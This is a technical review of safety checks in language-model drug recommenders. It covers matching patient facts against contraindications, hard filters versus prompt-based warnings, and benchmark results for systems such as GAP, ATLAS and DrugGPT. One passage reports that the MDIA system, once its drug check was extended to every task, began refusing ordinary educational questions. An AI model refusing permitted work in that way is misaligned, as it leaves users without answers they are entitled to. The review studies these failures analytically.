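In the team's example, an older patient with high blood pressure asks what to take for chronic knee pain. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can damage diseased kidneys, and the patient has not mentioned any kidney problems. ATLAS asks about them, and the patient turns out to have chronic kidney disease. ATLAS then moves these painkillers to the list of drugs to avoid and recommends paracetamol.

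The researchers tested ATLAS on 76 invented cases based on Korean and Japanese guidelines. Each case left out safety facts that the system could obtain by asking up to three questions.

| Measure | ATLAS | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions correctly revised after new information | 44.2% | 43.7% |
| Plans correct in every part | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Plans with an unsafe recommendation | 0% | 0% |

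ATLAS scored 73.9% for how much of the hidden safety information its questions revealed, so it often obtained the missing fact but then failed to make every change the fact required. On a separate set of 201 cases with complete patient profiles, 92.0% of its plans were correct in every part. Missing information probably explains much of the drop to 23.7%, but perhaps not all of it, because the two sets use different guidelines.

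An automated evaluator found no unsafe recommendations from ATLAS in 76 cases. This is encouraging, but it also found none from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. When three clinicians reviewed 40 cases from the two sets, the majority marked one ATLAS plan and two Gemini 3.1 Pro plans as potentially unsafe.

The test also avoids much of the difficulty of real conversation, because its simulated patients know the answers and ATLAS interprets their replies with fixed rules instead of a language model. In one case, a 79-year-old wanted a painkiller. ATLAS's first two questions revealed a kidney risk and a history of stomach disease. Its third question, about heart failure, did not change the plan.

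## Matching patient facts against drug restrictions

The program has to work out whether a patient's facts and a drug's restrictions are about the same thing. A patient's record may contain "type 2 diabetes" where the graph has "diabetes mellitus", or Cozaar where the graph has losartan. The program therefore converts both sides to standard codes and checks how the codes are related. This is mostly routine programming, but a comparison in the wrong direction blocks drugs that patients could safely take, and a careless check can treat a missing kidney result as a normal one.

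### The check step by step

For one candidate drug, the procedure looks like this:

```
screen(drug, patient):
    drug_terms      = active ingredients of the drug,
                      plus every class above them
    condition_terms = patient's conditions as standard codes,
                      plus every category above them
    current_terms   = active ingredients of the patient's current drugs,
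                      plus every class above them

    for each restriction r on any of the drug_terms:
        compare r's conditions with condition_terms
        compare r's numerical limits with the patient's measurements
        compare r's other drugs with current_terms
        result[r] = true, false or unknown

    return the verdict that follows from the results
```

Reducing a drug to its active ingredients removes the differences between brands and strengths. US drug labels contain the codes needed to do this. In the FDA's copy of a generic losartan label from Strides Pharma, effective July 2025, the 100 mg tablet has its own product code, which is linked to a code for losartan potassium and through that to a code for losartan itself. A restriction on losartan then applies to every tablet that contains it, including tablets that combine it with a second drug.

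Allergies need to be checked differently, against the drug's full ingredient list. The same label contraindicates the tablets for patients allergic to "any component of this product", and the components include mannitol, talc and other inactive ingredients. A program that keeps only the active ingredients would miss an allergy to an inactive one.

A restriction with several parts is true if all of them are true, false if any part is false, and unknown otherwise. For example, US labels rule out losartan with aliskiren in patients with diabetes. If the patient doesn't take aliskiren, the restriction is false, and the program doesn't need to check for diabetes. If she takes it and nobody has recorded whether she has diabetes, the result is unknown.

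The program checks each candidate drug against each of the patient's current drugs, so four candidates and six current drugs make 24 pairs. If the program may recommend several drugs at once, it also has to check the candidates against one another.

### Which way to climb the hierarchy

Patients have specific diseases, while labels often name broad ones. Write $c \succeq p$ if condition $c$ is the same as condition $p$ or a broader category that includes it. "Diabetes mellitus" $\succeq$ "type 1 diabetes mellitus", for instance. Let $X(d)$ be the conditions in which drug $d$ is contraindicated, including those it inherits from its classes, and $P$ the patient's conditions. The rule is

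$$\text{flag}(d) \iff \text{there are } c \in X(d) \text{ and } p \in P \text{ with } c \succeq p.$$

The program flags a drug if the drug is contraindicated in a condition the patient has, or in a broader category that includes that condition. For example, if a patient has cirrhosis, the program flags drugs contraindicated in liver disease, because cirrhosis is a liver disease.

Matching in the opposite direction produces false blocks. Suppose a drug is contraindicated only in cirrhosis, but the program accepts a match whenever the patient's condition is broader than the contraindicated one. It will block the drug for everyone with "liver disease" in their record. In a hypothetical group of 100 such patients, ten of whom have cirrhosis, the other 90 would be denied a drug they could have taken.

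A program that searches up the disease hierarchy and then back down can match a patient to diseases they don't have. For example, it can go from a patient's type 2 diabetes up to diabetes mellitus and then down to type 1 diabetes. Almost any two diseases share a category if the program goes high enough, so this kind of search could connect almost any patient with almost any contraindication.

When Rayeed and colleagues searched articles for contraindications, they did not count "liver disease" as a mention of cirrhosis, because the broad term doesn't identify the specific disease. This is sensible for measuring how much detail a text contains. But a safety check has to count the broad term as a match, because a warning about liver disease covers every patient with cirrhosis.

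A vague entry in the patient's record still tells the program something, because a patient with "liver disease" may have cirrhosis. It would be a mistake to ignore that possibility. Let $B(x)$ be the set that contains $x$ and every condition below it. A more careful comparison has three results:

$$\text{match}(c, p) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } p \in B(c), \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } p \notin B(c) \text{ but } B(p) \text{ and } B(c) \text{ overlap}, \\ \text{false} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

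If a patient's record lists "liver disease" and a drug is contraindicated in cirrhosis, the result is "unknown", and the program can prompt for the specific liver disease. It can skip this question if the patient has already denied having cirrhosis. The drawback is that vague records lead to more questions.

Climbing the disease hierarchy also needs an upper limit, because the top categories cover nearly every disease. Rayeed and colleagues removed categories with more than 400 descendants from theirs, which left 17,801 links among 11,788 diseases. A screening program could use a similar cut-off, but a pharmacist should check that it doesn't remove a broad category that appears on drug labels.

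A restriction on a drug class applies to its members, but a restriction on one member does not necessarily apply to the rest of the class. For example, the FDA's copy of a labetalol label, whose sections date from November 2019, includes a warning about rare but severe liver injury. A program that applied this warning to the whole class of beta-blockers would attach it to drugs that may not cause such injury.

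### Four verdicts

The program combines the results for all of a drug's restrictions into one verdict. The table lists the verdicts in order of priority, and the program returns the first one whose condition holds.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| blocked | at least one contraindication is true |
| unknown | no contraindication is true, but at least one is unknown |
| caution | all contraindications are false, but a milder restriction is true or unknown |
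| clear | all restrictions are false |

"Unknown" takes precedence over "caution" because the missing fact may rule the drug out. A program that returned "caution" in this case would give a routine warning without showing that a fact was missing.

If the program returned "unknown" whenever a relevant fact was missing, it would almost always return "unknown". The labetalol label contraindicates the drug in asthma, overt heart failure, several degrees of heart block, cardiogenic shock and severe slowing of the heartbeat. A patient who asks about her blood pressure won't have said whether she has most of these. Designers therefore have to decide which facts must be on record before the program can clear a drug. For labetalol, asthma would be an obvious choice. The program can assume that a patient typing questions to a chatbot doesn't have cardiogenic shock, which is a life-threatening emergency.

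A "clear" verdict means only that no restriction in the graph matched the patient's facts. If the graph has no entry for a drug, the verdict should be "unknown", because the program had nothing to check.

### The pregnant patient with bronchitis

Zhong and colleagues' example patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure and bronchitis. Suppose she also takes ibuprofen for her back, takes no other medicines and has said that she doesn't have asthma. The candidates are losartan, labetalol and lisinopril, another common blood-pressure drug. These are the restrictions that decide the outcome, along with a few that turn out not to matter:

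| Drug | Restriction | Patient fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| losartan | stop when pregnancy is detected | 30 weeks pregnant | true: contraindication |
| losartan | not with aliskiren in diabetes | no aliskiren | false |
| losartan | monitor kidneys if taken with anti-inflammatory painkillers | takes ibuprofen | true: caution |
| lisinopril | danger to the fetus from the whole drug group | 30 weeks pregnant | true: contraindication |
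| labetalol | not in asthma | no asthma | false |
| labetalol | not with a history of obstructive airway disease | bronchitis, type not recorded | unknown |
| labetalol | in pregnancy only if the benefit justifies the risk | 30 weeks pregnant | true: caution |

The verdict for losartan is "blocked", which depends on someone having stored the boxed warning as a contraindication. The match with ibuprofen requires looking up its class, non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, because the label names the class. This match doesn't change the verdict here, but it would matter for a patient who wasn't pregnant.

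The program can also block lisinopril, using a restriction from losartan's label. The label's boxed warning covers all drugs that "act directly on the renin-angiotensin system", a hormone system that raises blood pressure. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and losartan is an angiotensin receptor blocker, but both classes act on this system. If the designers attached the restriction to the broad group, the program finds it by following links from lisinopril to ACE inhibitors and then to the group. If they attached it only to angiotensin receptor blockers, the program won't block lisinopril unless the graph has a separate restriction for it. A pharmacist should check an inherited restriction against the drug's own label, but the restriction protects patients until then.

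Labetalol is harder because "bronchitis" can mean two different things. Acute bronchitis is usually an infection that clears up within weeks. Chronic bronchitis lasts for years, and doctors often count it as an obstructive airway disease. If the vocabulary also classifies it that way, the patient's "bronchitis" and the label's "obstructive airway disease" overlap, but neither includes the other. The verdict is therefore "unknown", and the program should ask how long she has had bronchitis.

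If the bronchitis is acute, the verdict becomes "caution" because of the pregnancy. The label permits labetalol in pregnancy when the potential benefit justifies the potential risk. The benefit can be large because untreated high blood pressure endangers both mother and fetus, according to a newer version of the label in PrescriberPoint's *Labetalol Hydrochloride (labetalol hydrochloride)* (2026). If she uses an inhaler that opens the airways, the drug comparison adds another caution, because beta-blockers can make some of these inhalers less effective.

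If the bronchitis is chronic, two programs with the same matching rule could reach opposite results for this patient, depending on which labetalol label text their graphs use. The 2019 label's "Contraindications" section rules out beta-blockers for patients with a history of obstructive airway disease, but its "Warnings" section allows labetalol in chronic bronchitis, with caution and at the smallest effective dose, if other blood-pressure drugs don't work or the patient can't tolerate them. The April 2025 wording that MedPath reproduces contraindicates labetalol in "bronchial asthma or obstructive airway disease". A graph built from that contraindication alone would block the drug.

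The program should run the same check on the drugs the patient already takes. She takes ibuprofen, which can harm the fetus at 30 weeks, but a program that screens only candidate drugs would never flag it.

### Metformin without a kidney test

The program's need for an "unknown" verdict is clearest with numerical limits. A 75-year-old man with type 2 diabetes might be a candidate for metformin but have no kidney test on record. The current US label, FDA's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026), contraindicates the drug if eGFR (estimated kidney function) is below 30 and advises against starting it if eGFR is between 30 and 45. It also requires doctors to obtain an eGFR before starting treatment.

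| eGFR | Verdict for starting metformin |
|---|---|
| not recorded | unknown |
| below 30 | blocked |
| 30 to 45 | caution |
| above 45 | clear, if no other restriction matches |

A simple database query can fail to distinguish a patient whose eGFR is missing from one with healthy kidneys. In SQL, comparing a missing value with 30 gives neither true nor false, and a query returns only the rows for which the comparison is true. A query for contraindications with "eGFR below 30" therefore returns nothing in both cases, so the program has to test for missing values separately.

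Zhu and colleagues' prescription checker reports an "information gap" if a rule it retrieves depends on kidney function and the patient's record has no value for it. For doses, the checker first looks for a rule that fits the patient exactly, such as one for a 65-year-old with a creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) of 25 ml/min. If there is none, it tries a broader rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and finally the standard adult dose. It then passes only the most relevant rule to the language model.

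Choosing a single rule suits doses, because the doctor has to prescribe one dose, but it would be wrong for contraindications, where every match counts. If kidney function is not recorded, the search might also end at the standard adult dose, and the rule about kidneys would never reach the model that looks for gaps. Checking for missing values before falling back to a broader rule would be safer.

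Sometimes the record has a number, but not the one in the restriction. A laboratory may report creatinine, a waste product in the blood, from which the program can calculate the eGFR. For men with creatinine $S$ above 0.9 mg/dL, the widely used CKD-EPI formula of 2021 is

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}.$$

With a creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, a 60-year-old man has an eGFR of about 32 and a 75-year-old man about 29. The screen returns "caution" for the younger man and "blocked" for the older one, so a program that compared creatinine with one fixed limit would get one of them wrong.

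### Names, spellings and codes

Matching works only if the program recognises the names. GAP links the names in a conversation to those in its graph with simple methods, such as synonym lists and edit distance (the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another). Edit distance is good at catching typing errors, but it can confuse drug names and medical terms, which often look alike but mean different things.

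| Names | Edit distance | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| losarten, losartan | 1 | yes, a typing error |
| hypertension, hypotension | 2 | no, high and low blood pressure |
| hydralazine, hydroxyzine | 3 | no, a blood-pressure drug and an antihistamine |
| Cozaar, losartan | 5 | yes, brand and ingredient |

No cut-off separates the true matches from the false ones. A limit of 5 would connect Cozaar with losartan but would also treat hydralazine as hydroxyzine. A limit of 2 would miss the Cozaar match and still confuse high blood pressure with low blood pressure. That confusion would be particularly bad for labetalol, which treats high blood pressure and is contraindicated in conditions that cause severe, prolonged low blood pressure.

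Choosing the closest name can also pick the wrong drug. If a patient who takes hydralazine types "hydrolyzine", the spelling is two letters away from hydralazine but only one away from hydroxyzine, so the program would check the restrictions for hydroxyzine instead.

A synonym list handles brand names by recording, for example, that Cozaar is losartan. It works only for the names on the list, so it needs regular updates and should include everyday words. Rayeed and colleagues searched articles with a program that matched only whole words, so that "asthma" did not match "asthmatic", and skipped names shorter than four letters. These rules avoid accidental matches in long articles, but in a conversation they would miss "I'm asthmatic" and "I had TB" unless the list contained other forms of these words that the program could accept.

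RxNorm gives each drug concept a code, so a program can compare codes once it has recognised the drug's name. Fan and colleagues' system converts the product code in the hospital record to an RxNorm code, and then finds the active ingredients. Product codes come in several formats, so the losartan package 64380-934-04 can also appear as 64380093404, with an extra zero in the middle. Fan and colleagues try versions with added zeros to find a match.

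They drop any drug they can't map. This loses some data when training a model, but in a safety check it would remove the drug from the patient's medication list, so the check would miss every interaction the drug might cause. A safeguard should keep the unrecognised name and mark the interaction check as incomplete.

Mapping problems can also remove restrictions from the database. For the prescribing system described in *SafeRx-Agent*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a table of contraindications from US drug labels. To avoid ambiguity, they discarded all 11,152 label records that had more than one RxNorm code. A label can have several codes because it covers several strengths of the same drug, so they may have discarded many unambiguous records. Reducing the codes to ingredients first would have kept those records.

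It is safest to look for an exact name or synonym first, convert any match to a code, and use edit distance only for names that are still unmatched. The program can then ask about the closest names (e.g. "Do you mean hydralazine, for blood pressure?"), but it should not choose one silently.

### Coarse drug categories

A program can recognise every name correctly and still raise false alarms if its drug categories are too broad. Many medication systems use ATC codes, a World Health Organization classification that groups drugs at five levels, from parts of the body down to single substances. Aspirin and paracetamol are in separate groups at the fourth level, but both belong to "other analgesics and antipyretics" at the third. A program that works at the third level would therefore flag paracetamol for patients with stomach ulcers because aspirin is contraindicated for them.

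Wang and colleagues measured how replacing fourth-level codes with third-level codes affected checks for drug interactions and contraindications. They checked each patient's real prescriptions from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public research databases of hospital records, first with the fourth-level codes and then with the third-level codes.

| Apparent rate | Fourth level | Third level |
|---|---|---|
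| interactions, MIMIC-IV | 30.1% | 64.0% |
| interactions, MIMIC-III | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| contraindications, MIMIC-IV | 0.43% | 1.06% |
| contraindications, MIMIC-III | 0.23% | 0.57% |

The patients were in no more danger at the third level, because the prescriptions were the same. A table caption in the paper describes the rates as the share of cases with at least one problem. But the formula in the appendix defines the interaction rate as the share of a patient's drug pairs that the check flags, averaged over all patients. A patient with drugs from nine groups has 36 pairs. If none of the nine groups merge, the check would flag about 11 of those pairs at a rate of 30.1% and about 23 at 64.0%.

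The contraindication rates look tiny because the formula divides by every combination of a drug and a diagnosis. A patient with nine drugs and twelve diagnoses has 108 combinations, so a rate of 0.43% would mean about one contraindication for every two such patients. The rates also exclude some dangers, because Wang and colleagues used only the "Contraindications" section of each label. Their table would therefore not include losartan's boxed warning about pregnancy.

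The interaction rate rises because of how they combine drugs into groups. They count two groups as interacting if any drug in one interacts with any drug in the other. If each pair of individual drugs has a probability $q$ of interacting, independently of the others, and the two groups make $n$ such pairs, the probability that the check flags the groups is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If the chance $q$ that a pair of drugs is flagged is 2%, comparing a group of four drugs with a group of five makes 20 pairs and raises the chance of at least one flag to 33%. For groups of eight and ten, the chance is 80%. These figures are only illustrative because real interactions cluster in certain drugs, but adding drugs to a group never reduces the number of flags.

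The same problem affects the fourth level, which Wang and colleagues recommend. By their count, the classification has 5,495 substances in 840 fourth-level groups and 248 third-level groups, or about 6.5 per fourth-level group and 22 per third-level group. The 30.1% is therefore probably too high as well. Wang and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they treat any pair missing from their tables as safe. That does lower the rates, but grouping raises them, and the figures don't show which effect is larger. A safeguard should compare active ingredients and use classes only for restrictions that apply to the whole class.

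### How errors multiply

To catch a risk, the program must extract the patient's fact, the graph must contain the restriction, and the names must match. Suppose these succeed 95%, 85% and 95% of the time, independently of one another. The share of risks that the program catches is

$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77,$$

so it misses about 23%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured all three for one system.

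The result doesn't depend much on assuming that the failures are independent. If they never coincided, the program would miss 5% + 15% + 5% = 25% of the risks. If they coincided as often as possible, it would still miss the 15% that are absent from the graph. Improving the other parts therefore can't reduce the misses below 15%.

| Extraction | Graph coverage | Name matching | Risks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
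| 95% | 85% | 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 85% | 95% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 14% |
| 76% | 85% | 95% | 39% |

In this example, better extraction helps only a little, while filling the gaps in the graph removes more than a third of the missed risks. When extraction is the weaker step, improving it helps more than filling the gaps. The last row covers this case with an extraction rate of 76%, roughly the share of conditions that Llama 3.3 70B found in hospital notes. Drug interactions are even harder to catch because the program has to recognise two drug names. If it recognises the other name 95% of the time, the share of missed risks in the first row rises from 23% to 27%.

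In tests by Zhu and colleagues, their method extracted about 85% of the facts in drug documents, and their complete checker found 26 of the 37 genuine problems in real prescriptions (70.3%), somewhat below the 77% in the illustration. The true share may be even lower, because the pharmacist used the same database to help identify the 37 problems.

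## Removing unsafe drugs before the model reasons

A program that has matched losartan with a patient's pregnancy can act on the match in two ways. A hard filter deletes losartan from the list before the language model chooses a drug. A soft pre-screen leaves losartan on the list and adds a one-sentence warning to the prompt. Only a hard filter can guarantee that the model won't choose losartan, and only if the model must choose from the list. GAP uses the soft form. Other tests of soft pre-screens found large gains in accuracy, but the models still gave many wrong answers even when the prompt contained the decisive fact.

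For the woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, the candidates are losartan, lisinopril and labetalol. A hard filter removes the first two, so the model receives only labetalol. With a soft pre-screen, the model receives all three names and a few sentences such as "Losartan is contraindicated in pregnancy", and it has to decide which drugs to exclude.

Hard filters suit older recommendation software particularly well because it can recommend only drugs that remain on its list. *RECOMED* (Zomorodi, Ghodsollahee and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a program that predicts which drugs will suit a patient and then drops those with severe or mild interactions. A language model generates text, so it can still name a drug that the filter removed.

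### GAP's verification step

Zhong and colleagues describe their check as excluding unsuitable drugs, which sounds like a hard filter. The procedure is softer than that:

1. The program searches the patient's graph and the drug graph for paths that fit patterns defined by medical professionals, and keeps the most relevant ones.
2. It checks a drug's contraindications, interactions and usage limits against the patient's facts.
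3. It turns the result into a sentence with a fixed template. For losartan, this could be "Losartan is contraindicated in pregnancy."
4. It adds the sentence to a prompt that also contains the conversation, the patient's graph and the full list of candidate drugs.
5. The model reasons step by step and writes its answer.

Losartan is still on the candidate list in step 4. The prompt describes the findings only as "relevant knowledge" but instructs the model to choose its answers from that list, so a model that recommends losartan follows the instruction.

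The warning may not reach the model, because GAP uses at most three prompts of this kind and a patient with several conditions and drugs can easily have more than three relevant paths. If the path about losartan and pregnancy isn't among those chosen, the model gets the drug's name without the warning.

### Bans in the wording of a prompt

A pre-screen that relies on a prompt remains soft however strictly the prompt is worded, because only a program can make it a hard filter. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the prompt for a second attempt lists "Banned" drugs that the model must exclude. The model may well comply, but no program enforces the ban. *PACE-RAG* (2026) describes one stage of its drug recommender as a rigid, mechanical algorithm, but that algorithm consists of instructions to a language model. One instruction is to keep every drug that the patient already takes. A model that followed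 it exactly would keep losartan for a woman who became pregnant while taking it, even though losartan can harm the fetus.

The wording of the prompt can also weaken a warning. The system in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) marks each condition attached to a graph fact as true, false or unknown for the patient. For a five-year-old boy, "in adults" is false and "eGFR < 30" is unknown. The final prompt then tells the model that warnings about a treatment do not disqualify it, because they show that doctors use the treatment. This is reasonable for mild warnings, but not for one as serious as the boxed warning about danger to the fetus on the US label for losartan.

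Leaving a flagged drug on the list is even riskier if the model tends to choose too many drugs. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) reports this tendency in a range of models tested on hospital records. Meta's LLaMA picked nearly every candidate drug. Newer models may be more selective.

### What a hard filter guarantees

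Write $C$ for the candidate drugs, $B$ for those with the verdict "blocked" and $Y$ for the drugs that the model chooses. A hard filter enforces

$$Y \subseteq C \setminus B,$$

so $Y$ contains no blocked drug, however badly the model reasons. This depends on three conditions. The list must be closed, because the program can't screen a drug that it doesn't know the model might choose. The model's output must be restricted to the list. And the facts must be right, since a missing restriction, an unrecorded pregnancy or a failed match leaves losartan in $C \setminus B$.

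Programmers can enforce the second condition with constrained decoding, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains for software commands. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Before each choice, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If $p_j$ is the original probability of token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

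$$p'_j = \frac{m_j \, p_j}{\sum_k m_k \, p_k}.$$

For simplicity, this example treats each drug name as one token. If the model gives losartan 60%, labetalol 30% and methyldopa, another blood-pressure drug, 10%, masking losartan raises labetalol to 75% and methyldopa to 25%. If labetalol were the only drug left, it would get 100% even if the model had rated it a poor choice, so the list should always include "none of these".

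Constrained decoding works when the answer is just a drug name, but a patient expects an explanation. A model writing free text can still name losartan after the program has deleted it, because the model learned in training that losartan treats high blood pressure. Masking the word "losartan" throughout the reply would be a mistake, since the reply might have to tell a pregnant woman to stop taking the drug.

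*MDIA* (2026) illustrates how an overly broad ban can lower a system's performance. The system answers medical questions. Before writing documents such as discharge handouts, it compares drugs with the patient's state and can then refuse the task or add a warning. When its developers extended this check to every kind of task, the score on a sample of 50 fell by 13.8 points. The model had begun to refuse educational questions that only mentioned a drug. The developers then limited the check to text that tells someone what to take.

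Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, separate choosing a drug from talking with the customer. Their prototype advises pharmacy customers in Finland on emergency contraceptive pills, which are few enough to list completely. One language model turns the customer's words into standard terms, for example "coeliac disease" into "severe malabsorption disorder". Another calls ordinary programs that compare these terms with a table of contraindications, and returns the pills that are safe for the customer. A third tells the customer the result.

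This is close to a hard filter, but it doesn't guarantee that the final answer is safe, because the third model writes freely and could change or omit part of the list. The filter also depends on the second model passing the right terms to the table. In an earlier version that relied on the model's own judgement, it sometimes took the first of several similar terms, such as potato starch and corn starch, instead of asking which one the customer meant. Sabel and colleagues have not yet published how often the prototype recommends the right pills.

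### False blocks that the model never sees

A hard filter also prevents the model from correcting the program's mistakes. If the program confuses the patient's acute bronchitis with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and deletes labetalol, the prompt contains neither the drug nor the reason for its removal.

*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) proposes a filter for a biomedical graph that removes a candidate only if the graph contains an explicit violation. Missing information therefore never causes it to remove a candidate wrongly. The researchers reason that the filter can't lose a correct answer, but this holds only if every violation in the graph is real. If the filter were used to check drugs, it would also let through unsafe drugs whose contraindications are missing from the graph.

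With a soft pre-screen, the model at least receives the warning and can overrule it. But it may not do this well, because the models that Hou and colleagues tested often kept a warning that didn't apply. In one of their questions, patients with a kidney clearance below 30 ml a minute need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol, but the patient's clearance is 52.

### Drugs that are unsafe only together

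Deleting drugs one at a time can't prevent every dangerous combination. If a patient with diabetes takes neither losartan nor aliskiren, each drug passes the check, but a model that chooses several drugs could recommend both. The program also has to restrict which drugs can be recommended together.

Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, do this for hospital patients and a closed list of 151 drugs. A model first gives each drug a score $s_i$ for the patient. An optimisation program then picks the $K$ drugs with the highest total score, subject to a limit $L$ on the number of interacting pairs:

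$$\max_{Y \subseteq C,\; |Y| = K} \; \sum_{i \in Y} s_i \quad \text{such that } Y \text{ contains at most } L \text{ interacting pairs}.$$

The simpler method is to take the highest-scoring drugs and, for each conflict, remove the one with the lower score. This can remove drugs whose combined score is higher than that of the drug it keeps. If drug A scores 10 and conflicts with drugs B and C, which score 7 each, the method keeps A and removes B and C, although they score 14 together.

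Agarwal and colleagues measured how well the recommendations matched the drugs patients received, using the Jaccard index (the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either). At the strictest of their three main limits, optimisation scored 0.403 and the simple method 0.379. Optimisation scored 0.421 at the loosest limit, so the stricter safety limit reduced agreement.

The program enforces the limit exactly, but even the strictest limit allows about 8% of drug pairs to interact. The lists averaged 27 drugs, which make 351 pairs, so about 28 interacting pairs could remain. Limiting the number of interactions makes some sense because they come from TWOSIDES, whose statistical signals are weak grounds for a ban. For contraindicated pairs, such as losartan and aliskiren in diabetes, the limit would have to be zero.

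### GAP's results on DialMed

Zhong and colleagues tested GAP on DialMed, a collection of Chinese online consultations about respiratory, digestive and skin problems. They compared GAP's recommendations with the doctors' and removed two kinds of prompt to see how much each contributed. Neighbourhood prompts contain general facts from the graph, such as which drugs treat a disease. Path-based prompts include the results of the safety check.

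| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| complete GAP | 54.3 |
| without path-based prompts | 48.9 |
| without neighbourhood prompts | 43.9 |
| without either | 36.2 |

Path-based prompts therefore add 5.4 points to a system that already has the neighbourhood prompts. They also include web search results and short suggestions from a language model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the check against the graph. The paper reports no test that removes only this check, which would have separated the effects.

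F1 is also a poor measure of safety. If the doctor prescribed one drug and GAP recommends a different one, GAP scores zero for that patient whether its choice is harmless or dangerous. If the doctor overlooked a contraindication, GAP's score falls when it avoids the drug. The 5.4-point difference means that the prompts brought GAP closer to the doctors' choices, which could have happened without preventing any dangerous recommendations.

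### Korean contraindication records

Bang and colleagues tested more directly whether written restrictions help a model recognise contraindications. Their system searches South Korea's drug safety rules for records related to a question and adds them to the prompt for GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. The test had about 100 questions each on pregnancy, children's age and drug combinations, and roughly half of the questions were about contraindicated drugs.

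| Topic | Accuracy without records | Accuracy with records | Contraindications missed with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 of 50 |
| children's age | 50% | 92% | 6 of 50 |
| drug combinations | 51% | 79% | 21 of 50 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for accuracy with records (87%, 94% and 89%), but the detailed counts of right and wrong answers fit the figures above.

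Adding the records improved accuracy but also changed the kind of error the model made. A model that calls every drug contraindicated would be right half the time and have an F1 of about 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). Without the records, GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.67 or 0.68 on all three topics, so it must have rejected nearly everything. It would have missed almost no dangerous drugs but been useless as an adviser. The records eliminated most of the false blocks, but the model began to miss risks, including 21 forbidden combinations that it passed as safe.

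Most of these misses began in the search. The database lists only contraindications, so when the search finds no record, the model treats the drug as allowed. For a combination, the search has to find the one record that names both drugs, but it looks for similar text instead of comparing drug codes. A hard filter using the same search would have let the same combinations through. An exact lookup by ingredient would probably have caught many of them.

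*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugGPT, which also puts retrieved knowledge in the prompt, some of it from a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs. DrugGPT correctly classified 97.1% of drug pairs as interacting or not, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4 without the retrieved knowledge. On questions about a drug's effects in pregnancy and with alcohol, DrugGPT scored 91.8% and GPT-4 46.5%. Recommending drugs was much harder. When DrugGPT was asked to list suitable drugs for patients in real consultations, it named only 35.3% of those the doctors had recommended.

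### Patient records and graph facts together

The Korean questions contain no patient record, so they don't test whether a safeguard can identify the relevant condition from one. A benchmark that Du and colleagues released in October 2026 does, with 3,200 yes/no questions about intensive-care patients, half of which ask whether a drug is contraindicated. The condition is missing from the patient's coded diagnoses, but laboratory values or an X-ray report reveal it. The correct answers come from PrimeKG.

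In one example, an 83-year-old woman is receiving the antibiotic vancomycin. Her creatinine is above 4 mg/dL, a sign of severely impaired kidneys, and PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication for vancomycin. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave "yes" a probability of 3% with only the laboratory values and reports, 0.2% with only the graph facts, and 65% with both.

The table shows the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions. Guessing would score 50%.

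| Information in the prompt | Condition in laboratory values | Condition in X-ray report | All 3,200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic record | 50.7% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| basic record, laboratory values and reports | 51.6% | 51.9% | 49.8% |
| basic record and graph facts | 56.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| all of these | 63.6% | 75.1% | 65.1% |

The model needs both kinds of information, but even with both it is wrong about a third of the time. In a held-out part of the benchmark, 1,199 questions had the answer "yes". The program failed to supply the necessary facts for only four of them, but the model answered "no" to another 442 (37%). When Du and colleagues gave the model only the graph facts that led to the answer, instead of the full set, it still missed 251 (21%). Where the missed questions were about contraindications, a hard filter with the same facts, already matched, would have blocked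 the drug.

The model answers "yes" only if it gives that answer a probability above 50%. A lower threshold would catch more contraindications but also cause more false alarms.

A shortened list of facts is particularly risky in a soft pre-screen. In a separate test on drug facts, the program gave the model at most 12 entries from lists that were often much longer. The model recognised only 48.3% of the true relations, compared with 91.1% when it received the complete lists, apparently because it treated anything not on the list as false. A note that the list might be incomplete helped with only one type of question. GAP's limit of three prompts could have a similar effect.

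The model also followed wrong facts as readily as right ones. PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated for patients with a dangerous reaction to heparin, although it is a standard treatment for them. Du and colleagues used 183,950 hospital admissions to separate contraindications that doctors seemed to respect from those they regularly ignored. Adding the facts to the prompt changed the model's accuracy, measured against PrimeKG, by similar amounts for both groups. This weakens the main argument for a soft pre-screen, which is that the model can detect and correct a false block.

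### Enforced rules and rules read as text

None of these studies directly tested whether a hard filter or a soft pre-screen is safer. A direct test would run both on the same patients, with the same model and graph, and count the dangerous recommendations made and the suitable drugs lost under each.

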